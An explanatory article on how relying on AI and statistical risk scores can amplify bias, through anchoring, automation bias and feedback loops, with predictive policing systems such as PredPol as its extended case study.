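# How relying on AI-generated risk assessments can amplify the biases behind them

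## Anchoring, automation bias and the loop between a risk score and its readers

A risk assessment is an estimate of how likely a harm is or how serious it would be. Police forces, hospitals, courts and child-protection agencies now take many of these estimates from statistical models, and some people get them from language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The estimate, called a "risk output" here, can be a score, a probability, a ranking or a few paragraphs of prose.

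In most of these settings a person still makes the decision, in the hope that they will catch the model's mistakes. This works only if their judgement stays partly independent of the model's output. However, readers tend to move their own estimate towards a number they have just seen, and to check less when a machine seems to be checking for them. Their decisions then affect which events people notice and record, and the next version of the model learns from those records. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a model's output changes human judgements or actions, and these change the data that the model learns from. If the first records were skewed, the loop may preserve the skew, reduce it over time, or produce bias amplification, meaning that a systematic error is larger after passing through a model or a person than it was before.

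### Once round the loop

In a hypothetical city, scaffolds collapse on two building sites. A passer-by phones the city's building inspectorate about the one in the east, and a clerk enters it in a database. The other collapses at night on a quiet site in the west, and the crew clears it up before morning, leaving no record.

The inspectorate trains a model on the database. The model estimates each site's probability of a serious accident within the year, and it gives one eastern site 8%. The inspector would have guessed 3%. After seeing the model's estimate, she settles on 5% and doubles her visits. On the extra visits she finds loose planks and missing guard rails, which she would also have found in the west if she had gone there. These findings go into the database, and the inspectorate uses them to train next year's model.

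The collapse was a reported incident, meaning that somebody brought it forward. The loose planks were discovered incidents, recorded only because the inspector went looking, and she chose where to look based on the score. Other things can skew the records too. Passers-by report what happens on busy streets, and the model may use recency weighting, giving recent events more influence than older ones, as some crime forecasts do. But much depends on the small shift in the inspector's judgment from 3 to 5, a kind of shift psychologists have studied since the 1970s.

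### Anchors and memories

Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen influences their own estimate more than it should as evidence. In the classic demonstration, from the 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. Subjects shown 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and those shown 65 gave 45%. The anchors differed by 55 points and the medians by 20, so about 36% of the difference between two meaningless numbers carried over into the estimates. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

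Tversky and Kahneman argued that anchoring occurs because people start from a given value and stop adjusting too soon. The starting value can also come from a person's own partial calculation. In one experiment, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product whose correct value is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw it written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw it written from 1 up to 8. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated from the result.

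*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 measured effects and put the average at about 0.8 of a standard deviation. This is large, and it stayed large after a correction for unpublished studies that found no effect. The effect shrank or vanished, however, when the anchor was a random number or one that people merely happened to see. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a review of replications on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar conclusion. A replication with about 5,000 people reproduced anchoring in ordinary estimation problems, but two attempts to shift people's valuations of goods by rolling dice in front of them found no effect. The famous wheel, which produces a random number, is therefore a weak example of an anchor. A risk score comes from an institution and concerns the case being decided, so it is more likely than a wheel to influence the reader, but that influence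 is also harder to call a mistake.

The same 1974 article described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The habit works well enough because common things usually do come to mind more easily, but so do vivid and recent events. Tversky and Kahneman mention that after seeing an overturned car by the road, people feel for a while that a traffic accident is more likely. This matters for the loop because the same recent event can influence both a reader and a model. If last month's scaffold collapse is fresh in the inspector's memory and also dominates the model's data, the score will seem to confirm her hunch, although both are based on that one collapse.

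People don't necessarily do better without a score. Tversky and Kahneman also gave subjects a personality sketch that held no clue to a man's profession. They told some subjects that he came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. In both cases, subjects put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%. They ignored the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs across all comparable cases. A model trained on decent records takes the base rate into account, and a reader who dismisses the model may not.

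### Automation bias in simulated cockpits

People using an automated aid often make no numerical estimate and only decide whether to act, depending on whether an alarm sounds. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied this in *Automation bias* with pilots of "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace dials. Automation bias, as they used the term, means that people follow automated cues instead of checking carefully themselves. It produces errors of commission, when the person acts on the aid's wrong advice, and errors of omission, when the person misses something the aid failed to flag.

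The clearest numbers come from *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on simulated flights. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

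Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six, and 23% followed all six. Yet over all 100 events, they averaged more correct responses than students without the aid, 88.67 against 83.68.

Checking an automated aid less closely makes sense if its errors are random, but it makes less sense if they cluster in, say, one neighbourhood or one group of patients, because human checking then weakens where the aid is wrong.

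The students put the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was really 94%, so blind faith does not explain the result. In Skitka's second experiment, neither adding a crew member nor flashing the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a difference. Teaching people about the two kinds of error cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but left omissions unchanged. Skitka then tried written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about which engine had failed, with the reliability of each stated side by side. The bias disappeared on average, and people mostly went with the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and discounting them.

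*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, treats anchoring as part of automation bias, especially when people abandon a correct first judgement after seeing a wrong AI output. The two overlap, but they are worth distinguishing because an inspector can check every guard rail herself and still give an estimate too close to the 8% risk score.

### How far readers move

Researchers usually measure the pull of advice by asking for an estimate, showing the advice, and asking again. The weight on advice is then

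weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight of advice is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. An inspector who moves her estimate from 3 to 5 after reading a score of 8 gives it a weight of (5 − 3) / (8 − 3) = 0.4. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. The gap of 0.16 between low and high quality is smaller than one might expect.

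An average weight of 0.4 on the risk score can hide large differences between readers. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out that people can be using a mixture of strategies even when it may look as if everybody blends their own estimate with the score. For example, the average weight is also 0.4 if four readers adopt the score and six ignore it.

If the reader's and the adviser's errors are independent and unbiased, the best weight to give the advice is the reader's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the two are equally accurate, that weight is 0.5, the benchmark that Bailey and colleagues use. If the inspector's typical error is 4 points and the model's is 2, the variances are 16 and 4, and she should give the model's score a weight of 16/20, or 0.8. By this standard, people usually give advice too little weight. *Algorithm-based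 advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring among the possible reasons. People may stay too close to their own first estimate, so anchoring can reduce a score's influence as well as increase it.

However, the benchmark depends on independent errors, which partly cancel when averaged. The loop tends to remove that independence. If the model learned from the inspector's own past findings, its score already contains her errors. Averaging does not reduce the errors she and the model share, and she will experience them as agreement.

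Assigning different advice at random isolates its influence more cleanly. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 employed adults in South Korea divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each participant then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one bold and one cautious, and could revise their own. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the gap between the two recommendations. Because the recommendations were assigned at random, revisions that people would have made anyway cannot explain this difference.

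That 37% is almost the same as the wheel's 36%, although the wheel's number was meaningless and the AI's was based on real product data. The size of the shift alone is therefore very weak evidence of whether people were being foolish.

### When following the score is reasonable

The best-known attempt to study anchoring on AI output runs straight into this difficulty. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, start from a formula for how a reader weighs up two possible answers:

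odds = (own evidence)^α × (model's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ.

Each bracket is a ratio that shows how strongly that source favours one answer over the other. For a rational reader, all three exponents equal 1. Anchoring means β is above 1, so the model's output counts for more than it should. The researchers could not observe β directly, so they measured how often people agreed with the model instead.

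In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They saw 15 training cases and then 36 test cases, each with a prediction from a simple statistical model. The researchers told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose training cases that matched this figure. The model was only 66.5% accurate on the test data, and the researchers reversed eight of its correct predictions, which lowered the accuracy to 58.3%. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. On the reversed cases, they rejected the model's answer 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The researchers read this as support for the adjustment account of anchoring, in which moving away from an anchor takes effort and people can do it when they have time.

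The second experiment had 479 workers and a weaker model that lacked three useful facts about each student which the workers could see. Workers on their own were right 61.9% of the time, and the model was right 60% of the time. Workers with the model were right between 61% and 61.9% of the time under every time rule, so the model did not improve their overall accuracy. But in cases where the model was wrong and had low confidence, unaided workers got 61.8% right, while workers who had the same 25 seconds and also saw the model's answer got 37.5% right. Labeling the model's confidence as "low" or "high" raised this to 43.8%.

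Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to calling this reliance anchoring bias. The experimenters had told people that the model was 85% accurate and had staged a training session that confirmed it, so relying on the model was sensible given what they knew. A person could avoid every loss from the model's wrong predictions only by ignoring it completely, and would then lose the benefit of its correct ones. In the second experiment, workers also followed fewer correct predictions in the conditions where they followed fewer wrong ones. Collins also doubts the first experiment, because the effect of time is barely distinguishable from zero and disagreement with the model does not show whether people are adjusting from an anchor or deferring unless they see a clear reason not to.

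The formula shows how much Collins's point could matter. Suppose the model is equally accurate on passes and fails. A reader who believes the 85% figure should treat the model's output as odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. An observer who knows that the true accuracy is 60% would treat it as odds of only 1.5 to 1. Since 1.5 raised to the power 4.3 is about 5.7, the observer would assign this rational reader a β of 4.3 and report severe anchoring.

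Collins goes further and argues that the usual problem is the opposite, because models often beat people at statistical tasks and people then spoil good predictions by adjusting them. That may well be right for many tasks, but it doesn't refute the other evidence. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right, yet they followed the aid when the two disagreed. In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told people outright that the advice was useless, and across four experiments people's answers still moved towards it. Misplaced but reasonable trust doesn't explain either result.

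To show anchoring on a risk output, researchers therefore have to establish how much weight its readers should have given it. They need to tell those readers truthfully how accurate the output is on cases like the ones in front of them. They also need estimates made without the output, either from the same people beforehand or from a comparison group, and they should vary the output at random to separate its effect from that of the facts of the case. Anchoring is any movement toward the output beyond what the deserved weight would produce. Counting only the cases in which the model was wrong will always make reliance look bad.

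The distinction matters less for the loop than for psychology, because a reader who rationally trusts a false accuracy figure passes on the model's error just as much as one who anchors. The remedies differ, however. More time may help the reader who anchors, while the one who trusts the false figure needs a true one, or experience of how the cases turned out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such experience. People discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-right assistant was no more persuasive than the always-wrong one (38% against 48%). Readers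 of risk scores often lack such feedback, because the accident that a score predicts may be a year away, and an inspection may prevent it.

### The arithmetic of the loop

A small model with invented values, not fitted to data, illustrates how these pieces combine. Suppose an office's staff overestimate the risk in one district by b percentage points. A share g of the training labels comes from outcomes their judgement did not affect, and these labels are unbiased. The rest carry the staff's bias, so the labels are off by (1 − g)b on average. The risk model multiplies this bias by a, copying it if a is 1 and exaggerating it if a is above 1. Experimenters have observed such exaggeration in trained models. The risk output is then off by a(1 − g)b.

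Readers give this output a weight w and their own view the rest. After one round their bias is

(1 − w)b + w·a(1 − g)b = b × [1 − w + w·a(1 − g)].

The bracket exceeds 1 only if a(1 − g) exceeds 1. Whether the bias grows or shrinks therefore depends on the model and its labels, and the readers' reliance sets the speed. Starting from a bias of 2 points:

| Amplification a | Weight on advice w | Unbiased share g | Factor per round | Bias after five rounds |
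|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 5.0 points |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.4 | 10.8 points |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 points |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 points |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 points |

Heavy reliance on the score makes the bias worse in the second row and better in the last. With a = 1.5, the turning point is g = 1/3. When more than a third of the labels are clean, the bias decays, and readers who rely heavily on the score lose their bias faster. In the third row, the model copies its labels perfectly and none of them are clean outcomes, so the original error persists indefinitely.

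The runaway growth in the first two rows depends on a strong assumption, that readers start each round with the shifted view they held at the end of the last one. If they instead return to their original 2-point bias each time and only the labels change, then with a = 1.5, w = 0.4 and g = 0, the bias of their final judgements climbs to 2.4 points, then 2.64, and levels off at 3. So it makes a large difference whether a model's bias has a lasting effect on people or influences them only while they can see the score.

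The other weak point is g. An outcome counts as clean only if neither the score nor its readers influenced whether it was recorded. In the building inspectorate, planks that the inspector found because she was following the score would not count, even if they were real. Findings from visits to randomly chosen sites would count, and phone calls from passers-by might, if people in the west were as likely to call as people in the east.

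## Crime forecasts trained on recent police records

Police forces have run a loop similar to the inspectorate's with real patrols. In "predictive policing", software forecasts where crime will occur, officers patrol those places, and whatever they record there becomes data for the next forecast. The best-documented system is PredPol, made by a company of the same name that the mathematician George Mohler and the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham co-founded. PredPol divided a city into squares about 150 metres wide and listed those with the highest expected crime for each shift. It used only the type, place and time of crimes in police records. The founders published the method, so other researchers could run it on their own data.

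### The earthquake model

The formula comes from seismology, where it describes aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, apply it to each square:

expected crimes per day = μ + Σ θω × exp(−ω × days since the incident).

The background rate μ covers whatever makes a place crime-prone all year round. The sum runs over past incidents in the square, each of which raises the expected rate for a while. Statisticians call the model "self-exciting" for this reason. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the effect fades.

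If two districts have the same background rate of 0.1 burglaries a day, with θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1, each burglary initially adds 0.03 to its district's daily rate, and this addition halves about every seven days. If the eastern district had burglaries one, two and three days ago and the western district had none, the eastern rate is now 0.1 + 0.03 × (0.905 + 0.819 + 0.741), or about 0.174. That is 74% above the western rate, and the whole difference comes from the three recent burglaries. After thirty more days without a burglary, the eastern rate falls to about 0.104.

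A forecast like this is a weighted count of earlier records, so it largely reproduces them. If the records are skewed, the formula cannot reveal the skew, because it uses no other information about the city.

In the working software, old records affected forecasts for longer than the example suggests. Every morning the software estimated how likely it was that an earlier crime had triggered each incident, then re-estimated the background rate from the past 365 days of records. If all three eastern burglaries counted as background, they would add 3/365, or about 0.008 a day, to that rate for a year. A burst of records therefore affects forecasts strongly for a few weeks, then weakly until the records are a year old.

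This made PredPol's forecasts quite stable. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 97% of the squares on the model's list were there again the next day, and 62% were there thirty days later. For the lists a police analyst drew up by hand, the figures were 27% and 3%. Analysts in Los Angeles worked mainly from maps of the last seven days' crimes, so in that city, at least, they gave recent crimes more weight than the model did.

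There are good reasons for giving recent crimes some weight. Criminologists have found that a burglary makes another one at the same address or nearby more likely for a time, a pattern they call near-repeat victimisation. Mohler and colleagues also tested the forecasts on days when officers did not have them, so that patrols could not affect the result. In Southwest, 4.7% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles occurred in the model's squares, against 2.1% in the analyst's squares and about 1% in squares chosen at random. In two divisions in Kent, England, the model's squares contained 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes, and the analyst's contained 6.8% and 4.0%. Ranking the Southwest squares by the last seven days of crime would have identified squares with only 2.9% of the crimes, so much of the model's advantage probably came from using a longer crime history.

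Five of the seven authors held stock in PredPol. More importantly for the feedback loop, the test compared forecasts with recorded crime, so any skew in both the training records and the later records would have counted as accuracy.

### Patrols and the urn

Seismographs register earthquakes wherever they happen, but the incidents in police databases depend on where officers go. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an observation that this difference is why the same forecasting method works for earthquakes and can go wrong for crime.

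Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced this problem to one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded incidents in district A and black balls for those in district B. Each day goes as follows:

1. The share of red balls in the urn is the current forecast of A's share of crime.
2. The officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour.
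3. In that district, the officer discovers an incident with a probability equal to the true crime rate there.
4. If there was a discovery, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which changes tomorrow's forecast.

These assumptions are favorable to the police. The officer has no prejudice, finds crime at the true rate in both districts, and visits each in proportion to the evidence.

Suppose first that the two districts have identical crime rates. The proportion of red balls settles at a random value rather than drifting towards one half, and that value follows a beta distribution that depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with six red balls and two black ones, A ends up with 75% of the patrols on average, although it has no more crime than B. The initial skew persists because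 the officer collects most of the evidence in the district that already has most of the balls. An officer who chose a district by tossing a fair coin each day would soon learn that the crime rates were the same.

The outcome is more extreme when the rates are unequal. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding an incident in A and an 11% chance in B, then in the long run every patrol goes to B, although a fair division would give it 52%. From an even start, B gains 11 recorded incidents for every 10 that A gains, which raises its share of patrols slightly above half. B then gains on A both because each patrol there finds more crime and because it receives more patrols.

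However, the urn can take extremely long to approach this limit. Leaving chance aside, the number of black balls grows as the number of red balls to the power 1.1. An urn that starts with ten of each needs about 30,000 recorded incidents before B gets two-thirds of the patrols, which takes about 800 years at one patrol a day. A shorter memory keeps a forecast more up to date, but it also speeds up the loop. In their simulations, Ensign and colleagues let every ball disappear with a probability of 1% per round, to imitate PredPol's limited training window. An urn with those crime rates would then hold only about ten balls at a time, and B would reach two-thirds of the patrols in about two years. With so few balls, chance can also remove one colour altogether, and that district then never gets another patrol.

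### Calls from the public

Real police databases also contain reported incidents, which arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues added them to the urn with an adjustable weight. Solving their equation for the districts with rates of 10% and 11% gives these long-run results:

| Weight on reported incidents | Share of patrols sent to B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
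| 100% | 52% (B's true share of crime) |

Giving even a small weight to calls from the public prevents one district from getting all the patrols. But as long as crimes discovered by police count at all, the district with more crime gets more than its share. The excess grows with the difference in crime between the districts, which is a problem because forecasts are most useful when districts differ.

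The table also assumes that residents of both districts report crime at the true rate. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues that dropped this assumption. Akpinar's group generated artificial crimes for Bogotá and deleted some according to how often victims in each district go to the police. Two different forecasting models then predicted too few hot spots in the districts that reported least, whatever the actual level of crime. The simulation did not include patrols, so a feedback loop did not cause this skew.

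It is also hard to guess which way crime reporting is skewed. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites 2019 US figures in which only 41% of violent crime victims had told the police, and White victims had done so less often than Black or Hispanic victims.

### Correcting for patrol frequency

Ensign and colleagues propose drawing a second ball whenever the officer discovers an incident, and adding the incident to the urn only if the two balls have different colours. If 90% of the balls are red, an incident discovered in A has a 10% chance of being added and one discovered in B has a 90% chance. New red balls then arrive at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × A's crime rate, and new black balls at 0.1 × 0.9 × B's crime rate. The patrol shares cancel out, so the urn fills in proportion to true crime. Survey statisticians make a similar correction when they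 give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

Reported incidents need no such filter, since they do not depend on the patrol. The method also works without access to the forecasting software, because it changes only the data that goes in. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated runs of a year each, using estimated rates of drug crime in Oakland, California. Of the patrols sent to the two districts with the most recorded incidents, the first district should have received 56.7%. Its share fluctuated around that value with the correction, though still with a lot of noise, whereas the uncorrected share varied wildly from run to run and did not settle there.

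To use the correction, a police department must know which incidents its officers discovered and how often they patrolled each place, and many departments may not. The Markup asked 38 jurisdictions for records of when officers had visited forecast locations, and only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough to analyse. Plainfield's crime reports did not state whether an officer had discovered the incident or a member of the public had reported it. The correction also does not remove the skew that arises if residents of one district call the police less often.

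### Drug records in Oakland

The Oakland data came from the simulation that drew wide attention to the problem, published in *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). Lum and Isaac wanted to compare police records with actual crime, which is normally impossible because nobody has a complete list of crimes. They chose drug offences because people report their drug use in a national health survey. They built an artificial population with Oakland's demographic make-up and used the survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

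Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm flagged the places where police had already made most of their arrests. If police had followed its predictions, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups. Lum and Isaac concluded that the algorithm "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

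The algorithm produced that result without feedback, by passing on a skew already in the records. Lum and Isaac added feedback in a separate simulation, where they increased recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the extra records back in. The gap between the expected crime rates of targeted and untargeted places then widened over the year. They assumed the 20% rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its real size.

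Drug possession is also close to a worst case, because it rarely has a victim who calls the police, so nearly all records of it come from police discovering it themselves. Police departments mostly bought PredPol to forecast burglary, car theft, robbery and assault, which victims often report. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler make this objection in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* and add that a feedback loop built on victims' reports would send police to places where citizens are asking for them. They also concede that pessimism may be warranted if a forecast uses arrests or crimes that police can choose whether to pursue. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mechanism than about which records police departments feed into the software.

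Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, starting from real crime data. Officers were more likely to detect a crime when there were more of them in the neighbourhood, and in half of the scenarios the public also reported 40% of crimes. The researchers compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot mapping, which sends officers to places with many past crimes and does not model how risk changes over time. One version of the hot-spot maps used the last month of crime data, and another used about a year.

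PredPol had the best average accuracy in seven of the eight scenarios and the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. Semsar and colleagues nevertheless concluded that its bias grew faster than that of hot-spot policing, so it might do worse over a longer period. Comparing the two versions of the hot-spot maps is a cleaner way to test the effect of using older records, because the maps differ only in how far back their data goes. The racial gap in police presence grew fastest with the one-month maps in five of the eight scenarios, and changed most slowly with the longer history in four. This is what one would expect if discarding older records speeds up the feedback loop.

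In some of the Baltimore scenarios, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods. Feedback enlarges whatever differences the first records contain, and those differences may not match patterns of historical discrimination.

### Forecasts on the street

Mohler and colleagues also tested PredPol's method with real patrols in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a division's officers got either the model's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked identical, and officers did not know there were two kinds. Commanders asked them to spend their spare time in the marked squares.

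At average patrol levels, the model's maps were associated with a 7.4% drop in crime, and the analysts' maps with a drop about half that size, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brantingham and colleagues later acknowledged that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the model's maps had reduced crime more than the analysts' maps.

The 7.4% figure is also weak because it compares days with more patrol time in the squares to days with less, and nobody randomised patrol time. Officers went to the squares when they were free, and a day with many crimes would have left them less free time. Days with more patrol time would therefore have had less crime even if the patrols deterred nobody.

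If patrols prevent burglaries that victims would have reported, a patrolled square will look safer in the next forecast, and the loop will tend to correct itself. The urn model leaves out deterrence, since a patrol in that model can only add to the records. The Los Angeles data contain a hint of deterrence. In Southwest, 46 of 986 crimes fell in the model's squares on days when officers did not have its map, compared with 38 of 981 on days when they did, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

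Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to look for biased arrests. The proportions of Black, Latino and White arrestees did not differ significantly between the model's days and the analysts' days. Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on the model's days. Arrests inside the marked squares were roughly twice as high on the model's days, but so was recorded crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on the model's days in the third, at 8.5% against 14.9%.

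This is evidence against the fear that a forecast immediately makes officers arrest more people from minorities. It does not show whether the arrests were fair to begin with, because the comparison was with the analysts' maps, which may have been biased too. It also does not cover stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Brantingham and Mohler were directors of PredPol.

The trial could not have detected a slow feedback loop in any case. Records from both kinds of day went into one database, which both the model and the analysts used the next morning. Any skew that built up over the months would have affected both sides of the comparison. To measure the loop, researchers would need to keep districts on separate forecasts with separate records for a year or more. None of the trials described here did so.

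Other trials randomised whole districts but followed them for only a few months. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) divided 20 police districts among four conditions. Districts either assigned a marked car to the forecast areas, assigned an unmarked car, only told officers about the areas at roll-call, or had no forecasts. The marked cars reduced expected property crime by 31%, and nothing else made a meaningful difference. The forecast areas were so small that they had very few crimes to count. CrimeSolutions reviewed the trial for the US Justice Department in *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* and judged that overall the programme had not had its intended effects.

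In Shreveport, Louisiana, three police districts used forecasts and three continued with ordinary hot-spot policing. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* reports no significant difference in property crime between the two groups. In two of the forecast districts, crime fell by an average of 35% in the first four months, but it rose again when the districts put less effort into the patrols. The evaluators also raised the possibility that the forecasts added too little to ordinary hot-spot maps to change what officers did. If so, the forecasts would also add little to the feedback loop between patrols and police records.

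### Whether officers followed the map

The feedback loop depends on officers patrolling the areas in the forecast. In Los Angeles they did, at least during the trial, spending around ten hours a day in the model's squares in each division.

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, generated 23,760 forecasts for Plainfield's police between February and December 2018. Officers visited 129 of those locations during the forecast period. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that Plainfield officials called even these visits coincidences and said they had never used the software to direct patrols. The Markup asked the other 37 jurisdictions whether any arrest had resulted directly from a forecast, and none could name one. In the 11 departments that shared arrest data, arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not the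 software had predicted a crime there that day.

The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that her officers often questioned the forecasts, and that many believed their own experience led them to similar predictions. That similarity is only weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate, because the software was trained on records that officers like them had made.

The Markup also checked Plainfield's forecasts against reported crimes, excluding locations that officers had visited. It found matches for 0.6% of the robbery and aggravated assault forecasts and 0.1% of the burglary forecasts. These low rates partly reflect how many forecasts the software issued. Plainfield had 5,722 forecasts for robbery and aggravated assault but only 139 reports of those crimes, so the success rate would have been only 2.4% even if each crime had matched one forecast. In Southwest Los Angeles,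 where the model outperformed the analyst by a factor of two, it still correctly predicted only about one crime for every hundred squares it marked.

Geolitica, which cost Plainfield $20,500 for the first year, anticipated 34 of the town's 336 reported crimes of the relevant types, or 10%. That is close to the best result in Kent, although the number and size of the forecast areas differed. A police chief deciding where to send a car would care more about the low share of forecasts that were correct. In the loop arithmetic, Plainfield's officers gave the forecasts a weight of almost zero, so any skew in the software could barely affect their patrols.

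The trials recorded where officers went and whom they arrested, but nobody asked officers for their own estimates of risk before and after they saw a forecast. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the maps changed what officers believed or whether officers anchored on the forecasts.

A system that ranked people provides better evidence that outputs can shape later records. Chicago's police kept a list of several hundred residents whom an algorithm had linked to future violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood found in *Predictions put into practice* that people on the list were more likely than comparable people to be arrested for a shooting. They suggest this may be because some officers used the list to find leads in unsolved shootings. If so, the list helped produce arrests that would later seem to confirm its predictions, even when the listed person was no more likely than others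 to have fired a gun.

### Systems in 2025 and 2026

PredPol's successor, Geolitica, has closed. In 2023, it arranged to shut down at the end of the year, and its customers moved to Resource Router, a patrol-management product from SoundThinking. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime-prediction code. SoundThinking already owned HunchLab, the forecasting software used in the Philadelphia trial.

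Police still use forecasts of where crime will happen. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from July 2026, describes the results of such forecasting as mixed but its careful use as promising. In February 2026, the University of South Florida and the police in Sarasota, Florida, began a pilot that forecasts crime patterns to help position patrols in real time, according to *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, from the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал.

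The British government has put £4 million into a real-time map that is supposed to predict theft, antisocial behaviour, knife crime and other violence across England and Wales. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* reported in January 2026 that the first prototypes were due by April and the full map by 2030. The head of England's College of Policing also hopes to use predictive tools to identify the 1,000 men who pose the greatest danger to women and girls.

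The US Border Patrol's system is perhaps the most exposed to the urn problem of those active in 2026. A September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, citing the news site 404 Media, describes units that analyse people's financial records and other data to pick out drivers who might be worth searching. Local police then stop these drivers without suspecting them of any specific crime. Police can find contraband only in the cars they stop, and no victim reports the contraband in the cars they don't. If the Border Patrol uses the search results to choose the next drivers, it will learn almost entirely from discovered incidents, unless it also stops some cars at random.

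## AI incident databases and the risk reports built on them

Hardly anyone actively looks for failures of AI systems, so the public record of them comes mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database collects articles that people submit and editors review, and it held 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses a language model to sort clusters of news articles. The monitor held 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to one. Researchers, software developers and insurers use these records to estimate which harms are likely and which are growing.

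### How a failure becomes a record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-stage funnel that a harm must pass through to enter an incident database. The harm has to be detectable, and somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure. A record of it has to exist and survive, and then reach someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

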